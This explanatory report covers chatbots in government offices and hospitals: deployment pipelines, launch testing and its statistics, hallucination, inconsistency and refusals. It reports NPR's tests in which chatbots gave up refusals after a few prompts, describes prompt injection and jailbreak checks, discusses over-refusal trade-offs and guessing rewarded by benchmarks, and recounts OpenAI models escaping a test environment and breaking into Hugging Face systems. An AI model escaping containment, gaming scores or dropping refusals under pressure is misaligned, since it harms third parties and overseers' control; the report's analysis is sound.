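# General-purpose chatbots in government offices and hospitals: remaining safety gaps and the limits of testing before launch

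## How government offices and hospitals use general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out written tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. Both run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Their makers did not design them for any one office or ward. The same model can find a bug in a program, explain a tax form or shorten a patient's history. Over the past three years or so, public bodies and hospitals in several countries have used these chatbots for such tasks.

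A chatbot's maker and its deployer share responsibility for how it performs. The maker trains the model. The deployer is the office or hospital that puts the chatbot into use, and it chooses the chatbot's documents, writes its instructions and decides who may use it. The deployer normally also runs launch tests, meaning any evaluations done before the chatbot opens to those users. These tests are worthwhile because even the strongest models sometimes produce a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, and a persistent user can sometimes steer them past their safeguards. Failures that remain after the maker and the deployer have applied their fixes are called residual gaps. Whether a launch test reveals them depends on the kind of test, its size and how closely it resembles daily use.

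### Who reads the answer

Government offices and hospitals use chatbots for much the same tasks: finding rules, drafting texts and shortening long ones. But the readers differ, and the reader is often the last person able to catch a mistake. A benefits officer who asks for a draft letter can usually tell when it misstates the rules, while a member of the public who asks whether they qualify for a benefit is less likely to notice a wrong answer because they don't already know the right one.

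Chatbots for the public mostly help people find official rules, such as which form to fill in, what a permit costs, or when a payment is due. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the British government's published guidance, is the best documented.

Government office staff use chatbots to help with reading and writing. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies, lists common uses that include drafting documents and briefings, summarizing long reports, searching agency information, and sorting incoming email. Gallup found that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, and that 21% used it daily or several times a week (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). Some governments, including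 the state of Massachusetts, now provide a chatbot to their employees.

A more widely quoted number is the count of federal AI "use cases". Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611, a rise of 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives nearly the same total but a rise of only 69%. The two start from different counts for 2024: 1,757 in the first, and roughly 2,130 implied by Brookings' percentages. Neither figure is a good measure of chatbot use. The inventory covers every sort of AI, and OMB lets agencies report drafting, summarising and similar everyday uses collectively, so the most common chatbot work adds little to the total.

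In health care, clinicians and patients read the output. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians early that year. Of those who answered the relevant question, 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. Some 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise patients' charts. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who are only aware of AI in their practice; 72% reported at least one use. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a later survey by West Health and Gallup, in which 89% of 1,007 clinicians had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it. Primary care doctors' most common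 routine use was looking up medications, at 78%. Both surveys also count specialised medical software, so their figures are upper limits on the use of general-purpose chatbots.

*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of US hospitals surveyed in 2024 had generative AI inside their electronic record system. OpenAI has since linked ChatGPT to records in Epic, one of the largest such systems.

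Patients mostly use chatbots without any hospital's involvement. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that people use them to attempt their own diagnoses and to make sense of laboratory results. Patients also use them to prepare for appointments, which doctors tend to like. In TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026), the family physician Douglas Spotts recommends this, provided the patient then goes through the material with a clinician. The same article cites a KFF finding that 42% of people who ask AI about their health never follow up with a professional. No clinician checks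 the chatbot's answers before these people act on them.

### One question on its way through the system

A deployer's chatbot is a chain of parts, and the language model is only one of them. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives an unusually full description of the British government's own chain and is the main source here. In one of its examples, a person types "How do I apply for a UTR?", referring to the number that identifies a taxpayer.

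Users control little beyond the wording of their questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS), as the deployer, controls the app around the chatbot, including the opening screens that warn that it sometimes gives wrong answers.

Each question first goes through the incoming guardrail. Guardrails are separate checks that block unsuitable questions or answers. This one uses simple pattern-matching to reject any question containing something shaped like an email address or a run of 16 digits, because the user may have pasted in personal data. It also checks for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make the model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a language model does this second check and returns "pass" or "fail". GDS writes the rules, but a model that GDS did not train applies them, and it can misinterpret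 a question just as the main model can.

The model then assigns the question to one of the categories GDS defined. The system answers a greeting with a greeting, and it treats a request for personal advice differently from a question that published guidance can settle.

The UTR question next goes to retrieval, which fetches passages from chosen documents and gives them to the model to answer from. GDS started with more than 700,000 pages, removed the types likely to hold personal data, and kept about 100,000. Software split these at their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages. A second, smaller model from Amazon converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026),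 a further step moves current and authoritative pages up the ranking. The deployer controls almost all of this process. If the search returns the wrong page, the model may write a fluent answer based on it.

At one hospital in Japan, a chatbot answered questions about the hospital's own documents far more accurately when it could search them. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff assistant that has run inside Hokkaido University Hospital's closed network since September 2026. Its model, Kimi K2.6, scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination. Without access to the hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines, however, it correctly answered only 10.7% of 180 questions about them. A high exam score is therefore almost no evidence that a model can answer from a particular hospital's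 rules. Giving the model ten passages from a single search raised its accuracy to 81.3%, and letting it run its own searches, read further and execute small programs raised it to 97.2%. Nearly all of the last gain came from questions that required filtering or counting across many entries, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%, because ten passages are not enough material for a count over thousands of files.

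Next the software attaches the deployer's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, to every question. GDS instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The Hokkaido team tells its model not to fill in unclear numbers or dates with plausible values when it reads scanned forms. The deployer writes these instructions but cannot enforce them the way a programmer enforces a rule in code. DSIT's wording reflects this when it says the system "specifically requests" that the model ignore its earlier training. The model also receives the instructions, retrieved passages and question as one stretch of text, so it can wrongly treat text inside a document or web page as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

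The model then writes the answer, and its maker controls this step. Anthropic trained the Claude model named in DSIT's record, and GDS does no further training. GDS can choose a version, watch for changes and decide where the model runs. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, it runs in accounts that GDS controls, where Anthropic cannot see the questions. This protects users, but Anthropic will not notice a run of bad tax answers, so GDS has to find them. The Hokkaido hospital has more control because Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means anybody can download its files. The hospital runs its copy on its own server, and the maker cannot alter it.

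The draft answer still has to pass the outgoing guardrail, which is another call to a language model. The model checks the draft against a numbered list of things to exclude, such as personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, and returns the numbers of any rules it breaks. Only a draft that passes reaches the user, with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

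Other deployments lack parts of the chain. An office that buys a finished assistant from a software company may control only a few settings and its own staff rules. When a patient uses ChatGPT at home, there is no deployer.

### What the kinds of launch test observe

US federal rules require minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment, for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that serve as the principal basis for significant decisions about people. OMB's reporting form has a multiple-choice field for whether an agency did this testing but no field for the result. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Even a complete form would not show which kind of testing was done, because "tested" can refer to at least six different activities.

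A fixed question set is the easiest test to repeat. Developers collect questions, write down the right answers, and run the whole set again after each change to the system. A program or another language model marks the results. GDS's measures include factual precision (how much of what the answer states is correct), factual recall (how much of the ideal answer it includes) and groundedness (whether its statements follow from the retrieved passages). A fully grounded answer can still be wrong if the retrieved page is outdated. Question sets work very well for comparing two versions of a system, which is how Enda and colleagues used theirs, running each question three times to allow for variation between tries. They don't show how the system handles questions nobody thought to write. The development team wrote the Hokkaido questions, so the 97.2% result applies to the sort of question developers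 expect.

In expert ratings, a specialist instead of a program reads each answer and judges whether it is correct, complete and safe. GDS used content designers and subject experts from other departments. Specialists can notice a missing exception or an unsafe dose that an automatic marker misses, but they are slow and expensive, so the samples tend to be small. They also already know the subject when they read the answer, while the eventual user may not.

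In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. This can show that a weakness exists, sometimes within minutes, but not how often it will cause failures in ordinary use. If 5 out of 200 attacks succeed, that does not mean 2.5% of ordinary conversations go wrong, since ordinary users do not behave like attackers. A failed attack also does not rule out a weakness, because the attack may succeed after someone has worked on it for a week.

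In tests with simulated users, a second language model plays a citizen or patient and talks to the chatbot over several turns. The deployer can run thousands of these conversations overnight and see errors that build up gradually, as when the chatbot accepts a false premise early on. These tests are less realistic than conversations with real patients, who often leave out the fact that matters, because simulated patients tend to be articulate and to supply relevant facts when asked.

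A pilot opens the system to a limited number of real users, which lets the deployer see what people ask, how they phrase it and where they give up. Pilots are common. Among the federal uses for which Brookings had the information, nearly 60% were in a pilot or at an earlier stage. Satisfaction scores from a pilot can mislead, because a user who receives a confident wrong answer may leave satisfied, so someone also has to read the logs.

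To find out whether people do better with the chatbot than without it, a deployer needs a controlled trial. The trial randomly assigns people to use the chatbot or manage in some other way, then compares outcomes, such as whether they chose the right form or level of care. Of the six tests, only this one measures the chatbot and its user together against an alternative. It is also the slowest, and the maker may well have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

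### What a clean run of tests can rule out

Any test a deployer runs covers a finite number of cases. If none of them fails, the failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that the testers saw no failures by luck. A short calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

Let p be the true probability that a single use fails. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

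(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. The Canadian statistician Hanley described the rule in a 1983 paper. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), a group of surgeons in Cologne, used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to challenge fellow surgeons who reported operations with "zero" complications. They recommend it for n above 30.

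If a chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1% (the exact equation gives 0.99%). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 1%, a chatbot that handles 10,000 questions would give about 100 bad answers, though the 300 clean tests are equally compatible with none. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses one in a million as its example of how rare an unsafe output can be in a well-trained model, and contrasts it with a test budget of ten tries per question.

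When some tests fail, the failure rate can be estimated as a range, called a confidence interval. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters checked 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, or 3.61%, with a 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. Over 10,000 similar uses, that would mean between about 190 and 610 failures. Comparisons between two versions are even less certain. In the same evaluation, one setup failed 6 times out of 72 and the plain version failed once out of 72. There may be no real difference between them, because the interval runs from 0.6 percentage points in favour of the first setup to 15.7 points against it.

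This arithmetic rests on two assumptions, and chatbot tests fit neither well. One is that the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 questions asked ten times each. If failure depends mainly on the question, the repeats add little information, so the effective number of tests is closer to 30 and the upper limit on the failure rate is near 10% instead of 1%. Three hundred rewordings of a few questions have the same problem.

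The other assumption is that the tests reflect real use and that the system stays the same. If a chatbot answers 300 tidy questions from a hospital's own developers without a failure, that result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for that model and similar questions. The rate could be higher when a tired nurse types half a sentence, or after the maker replaces the model. More tests of the same sort would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve this problem, because the interval accounts only for random variation in sampling and assumes the sample came from the right population.

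## Why the strongest models still give wrong or unsafe answers

Waiting for a better model is reasonable for some failures found in launch tests, but others have causes that a stronger model does not remove. Newer models guess less often than older ones, and models that reason step by step can count the letters in a word, which earlier ones often got wrong. However, the same question can still get different answers on different tries, and training a model to refuse improper requests covers only some of the ways people make them. A maker may also build some of its protections into its consumer app rather than into the model that an office buys.

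### Guessing

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of one of them and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. The correct date is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this failure to introduce a general argument about how developers train and score models.

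The argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text how likely any given passage is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from many examples and apply it to new words. It can't work out a particular person's birthday this way, so if the training text never mentions the date, the model can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones. The model will still tend to complete a sentence about that person's birthday with a date, because the training text contains many sentences that state somebody's birthday.

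To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with an easier task, which is to look at a finished answer and judge whether it is valid. Half of the answers to be judged are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any model can act as the judge, because one can count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that rarely wrote errors would therefore also be a good judge. It follows that a poor judge must write errors, and the paper proves a minimum:

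error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of possible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies at the threshold. It is usually small because pretraining reduces this difference. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, the model can do no better than chance at judging whether a given date is correct, so its error rate in judging is about one half. The minimum rate of wrong answers is then close to 1, so nearly every date the model writes for such a person will be wrong.

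A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate the share that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A permit fee listed on a single council web page is like one of those birthdays, whereas the standard rate of income tax appears on thousands of pages.

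Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements, and they could train it to abstain, meaning to say that it does not know or cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues then explain why models still guess so much after this further training.

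Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts c points for a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

which is greater than zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That fraction is the confidence above which answering pays.

With c = 0, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats an abstention. On 100 questions where its best answer has a 1% chance of being right, a guessing model can expect 1 point and about 99 false statements, while a model that abstains gets nothing. With c = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence. With c = 9, it pays only above 90%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2, or −1. (Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in terms of the threshold. They give 2 as the penalty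 that matches a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

Most benchmarks give a model no credit for saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave none. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Tuning models to do well on such tests will favour guessing, even if developers also run a separate hallucination test. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

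The mathematics describes an ideal test-taker, so it can't show how strongly public benchmarks shape any one company's training. Companies keep most of that information private. Comparisons between current models at least show how much room there is for improvement.

### How much guessing remains

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar case against unpenalised errors when it launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. At the time, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm's main score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which corresponds to c = 1. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

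Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, puts this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Combining the rates with the main scores, 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5, gives a rough breakdown. Opus answers about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 37%. Which model is better depends on the cost of an error:

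| Points deducted for a wrong answer (c) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | A program that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 65 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | −91 | 0 |

Artificial Analysis publishes the scores for c = 1, and the other rows are calculated from the breakdown. They assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, although a model might well abstain more often if its instructions mentioned a heavy penalty. The questions are also deliberately hard tests of recall, and a benefits office mostly gets easier ones. Still, an office that subtracts nine points for a wrong deadline and adds one for a right one would rank these two models in the opposite order from an office that counts only right answers.

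Among questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers falsely ranges from 4% for Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that makers can remove much of this gap if they choose to. OpenAI has already reduced its rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised question set that leaves out questions that had become too easy, so it does not necessarily mean that the newer model guesses more. But even Argon gives a false answer to about 40 of every 1,000 questions that it fails to answer correctly.

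A penalty also works only where the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers are not always guesses, because models can reproduce common human misconceptions. If a false belief is very common in the training text, the model may assign it a probability of 95%, and it will then answer wrongly even with a penalty of c = 9.

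Deployers can try to make up for this by instructing a model to abstain when its documents lack the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of such an instruction on three older OpenAI models. The instruction alone removed every false answer from two of them, but those two also declined to answer 10% of the questions that they could have answered. Because the test used only 50 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, even when no failures were observed. The third model still answered 6% of the time when it should have abstained, and an added check reduced this only to 4%.

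Retrieval addresses wrong answers by supplying facts the model lacks. It greatly improved results at the Hokkaido hospital, where the model could answer few questions about local rules without it. But Kalai and colleagues observe that the usual scoring methods still reward guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also does little to prevent reasoning errors. In ten tries at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", even though the word was in the prompt. A later model from the same company, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

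Chatbots that search the open web can repeat unreliable material they find there. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that US political campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. Researchers quoted in the article found that chatbots relied on less trustworthy websites when asked about accusations against a candidate. An office can avoid this by limiting retrieval to its own documents, as GDS does, but it then has to keep them up to date.

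Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the harm it does, and that no general benchmark can set this penalty because the harm varies with the use and the user. A deployer is better placed to set it, because it can decide how many "please call this number" replies it will accept to prevent one answer that gives a wrong deadline. It can then score its launch test accordingly.

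### Different answers to the same question

A language model generates its answer one piece of text at a time rather than looking up a finished one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones, favoring the likelier. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers. A small change of wording also shifts the probabilities.

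Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, so they don't show how consistently it answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly. Its 544 questions, some with pictures, are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The researchers, at Google, tested 18 models, some among the most capable and others cheaper and faster.

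On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, and each solved every family at least once, so they have the necessary ability but do not apply it consistently. When the researchers required a model to succeed on every repeated try and close variant, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop comes from requiring several successes in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time.

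Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. An office that switches to a cheaper model based on its best results could lose far more reliability than it expects.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot fails in an ordinary office. The pattern of errors is still useful. Reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. This matters for hospitals that give models scanned forms or photographs. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) does report significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months.

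Testers should ask a chatbot each question several times before launch. If it answers a question correctly 97% of the time, a tester who asks once will very probably record a pass. But if 10,000 people ask that question after launch, about 300 will get a wrong answer.

Chatbots can also answer the same question differently from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. The subjects included voter identification and support for asylum seekers, topics people also look up on government websites.

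Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Clear failures of consistency were rare, although one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Outdated information was more common, with chatbots sometimes giving an old policy or figure as the current one. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so someone in Glasgow could follow a rule that applies only in England.

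Repeating a test daily can reveal a change that a test on one afternoon would miss. It can't by itself show whether the change came from chance, a model update or a change in the web pages the chatbot found. Repeating the same 22 questions for ten weeks also doesn't test any other subjects.

Deployers can partly remedy inconsistency by having the system draft several answers and withholding the reply, or passing it to a person, when the drafts disagree. This costs more for every question, and it misses errors the model makes every time.

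Consistent errors are common enough to matter in medicine. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (*Do No Harm?*, 2026) examined 1,500 medical chatbots from OpenAI's store, where anyone can publish a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools added. They gave each chatbot one clinical case five times and scored the answers automatically. Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots fell below the researchers' threshold for factual accuracy. For comparison, they also tested ten open-source medical models, which were generally more consistent across the repeated tries but considerably less accurate. A hospital that tested only for consistency could therefore choose the less accurate system.

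User feedback would not have led to a better choice of chatbot. Among the 1,000 most popular chatbots in the store, Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a chatbot's number of conversations and its accuracy, and reviews were no better as a guide. A single clinical case is a narrow basis for judging any one chatbot, but the results across so many are fair evidence that popularity is a poor indicator of accuracy.

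### Why refusals are incomplete

People also ask chatbots for things the chatbots should not provide. Developers deal with this mainly by training the model on example requests paired with the responses they want, and by rewarding it for refusing improper requests. Unlike a rule in ordinary software, which blocks everything that matches it, this training only makes a refusal more likely when a request resembles the examples. No set of examples can cover every wording, language and pretext, so the model may answer a request that looks different from the examples even though its purpose is the same.

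More training examples help, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the text of a question and its answer is sometimes not enough to judge whether the answer is right. They have factual questions in mind, but the same is true of refusals. A ward pharmacist and a person at risk of self-harm could type exactly the same question about the largest safe dose of a drug, and no amount of training on the words alone would let a model tell them apart. A hospital can do better by restricting a tool to staff who log in, because it then knows who is asking, which the tool's maker did not.

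When a question's wording doesn't make clear whether it is proper, a stricter safeguard also blocks more legitimate questions. Suppose a hypothetical hospital chatbot receives 10,000 questions, 10 of them improper. A safeguard that stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest refuses about 100 legitimate questions. If tightening it to stop all 10 raises the rate of wrong refusals to 5%, it refuses about 500. Because improper requests are usually a small minority, even a low rate of wrong refusals can block far more legitimate questions than improper ones.

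Chatbots that refuse a request at first may comply after a few more prompts. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five popular chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI listed candidates to suit the voter's stated politics. Google's Gemini did not. Claude first told the liberal voter "I won't tell you who to vote for", but later named one candidate for each race.

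Tim Chambers, whose consulting firm tests chatbots' election answers, calls these "leaky refusals". The model writes a refusal and then supplies much of what it declined to give. A launch test that graded only the first reply would have passed all five chatbots. NPR's experiment was small and, like any red-teaming, does not measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

People can also reasonably disagree about whether the lists were a failure. A policy specialist at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that chatbots should explain where candidates stand and never recommend one. But many voters want help applying their own criteria, and a firm refusal leaves them without it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one such voter, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia. He recalled that ChatGPT had once answered a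 political question with "I can't help you with that". When he tried again before the midterms, it agreed to compare candidates by criteria he chose and said that it should not tell him how to vote. Both NPR reports concern roughly the same line, between explaining candidates' positions and recommending a candidate, and a model that never crosses it will probably refuse some people like Johnson.

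A deployer can add a guardrail, as GDS did with its check for jailbreaks. If the model and the guardrail each miss one improper request in ten, and their misses are independent, about one in a hundred gets past both. But when the guardrail is itself a language model trained on similar text, the same unusual wording may mislead both, and the true rate will be between one in a hundred and one in ten. A guardrail also adds wrong refusals, because a legitimate question now has to pass two checks. Prompt injection is even harder for the guardrail to catch, because the user's request may be proper while the malicious instructions are inside a document.

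### Whether a bought model has the app's protections

Many deployers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. A maker's consumer app includes the model and whatever the maker has added to it, such as standing instructions, web search, extra checks and links to official sources. API access may come without some of these additions.

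Chambers's firm tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. According to NPR, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures in October 2026 were outdated or wrong. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Performance depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked how to vote in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

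Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the testing through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that a separate internal study had found Claude's responses through the API comparable to those on the website. Microsoft did not dispute the results for Copilot and said it had improved the product's answers about elections.

Neither statement settles the matter, because Anthropic said only what may have happened, and outsiders cannot easily check an internal comparison. Either possibility is a problem for a public office. If Anthropic is right, an office that buys Claude through the API could lack protections that members of the public get in the app. If IFPG is right, the app's safeguards made little difference to these errors, and an office could not rely on them even if they came with the purchase.

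In 2024, some 50 election officials, researchers and others put voters' questions to five models through their APIs. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that the group rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, and notes that an API does not exactly reproduce what people see on their phones. Those models are long out of date, but one company's response is still relevant. Anthropic said it would add a measure to provide accurate voting information because it did not retrain its model often enough to keep up with particular elections. That measure was separate from the model, so a deployer using the API would need to find out whether it was included.

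*AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), written by the testers themselves, describes two further cases. Google had said in December 2023 that it would stop Gemini from answering some questions about elections, yet through the API Gemini gave long and often inaccurate answers, some with links to websites that did not exist. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections, but public chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, were already running on it. Meta had left it to the companies deploying the model to protect voters, and users could not tell whether anyone had done so.

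Before launch, an office can check at fairly low cost whether its own system lacks protections that the model maker's app has. It can send the same questions to both, several times each, and have someone who knows the rules mark the answers. If a protection appears only in the app, the office will have to build it, buy it or do without it.

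## GPT-5.6 in US federal offices: what approval covers

US federal agencies can buy a chatbot service whose security another part of the government has already reviewed, which saves each agency much of the checking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal staff this way in the summer of 2026. Sol is the most capable of its three models, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. OpenAI, the US and British governments and several outside laboratories tested them before release. The published results mostly concern security and dangerous misuse, so each agency still has to check whether the answers are right for its own work.

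### How the models reached federal staff

Federal agencies could buy ChatGPT before GPT-5.6 existed. OpenAI offered them ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received a "Moderate" authorisation from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies.

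In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small, government-approved group. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, examined the models, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July.

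A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and cited an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. If the official is right, the government tested GPT-5.6 but never approved it, and agencies can't treat the public release as an official judgment that the model is fit for use.

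Federal customers got access the next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Nextgov/FCW, early August). An unnamed source added that all staff of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got several of the models in late July, including Sol at various reasoning levels, which control how much the model works on a problem before answering. Both said the models came under OpenAI's existing authorisation, and neither described a new review.

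By then Sol had taken part in an attack on another company. During an internal test of hacking ability in July, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to Sol, both running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Federal access began before the attack became public, and HHS staff got the models around the time of the disclosure or soon after.

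Two days after the disclosure, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said of any company that approaches information security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Agencies still had access to the models in August. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. The attack is a reason to ask how well OpenAI contains its models, but it is poor evidence of how ChatGPT Enterprise, with its normal safeguards, answers a question about travel expenses.

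### What FedRAMP examines

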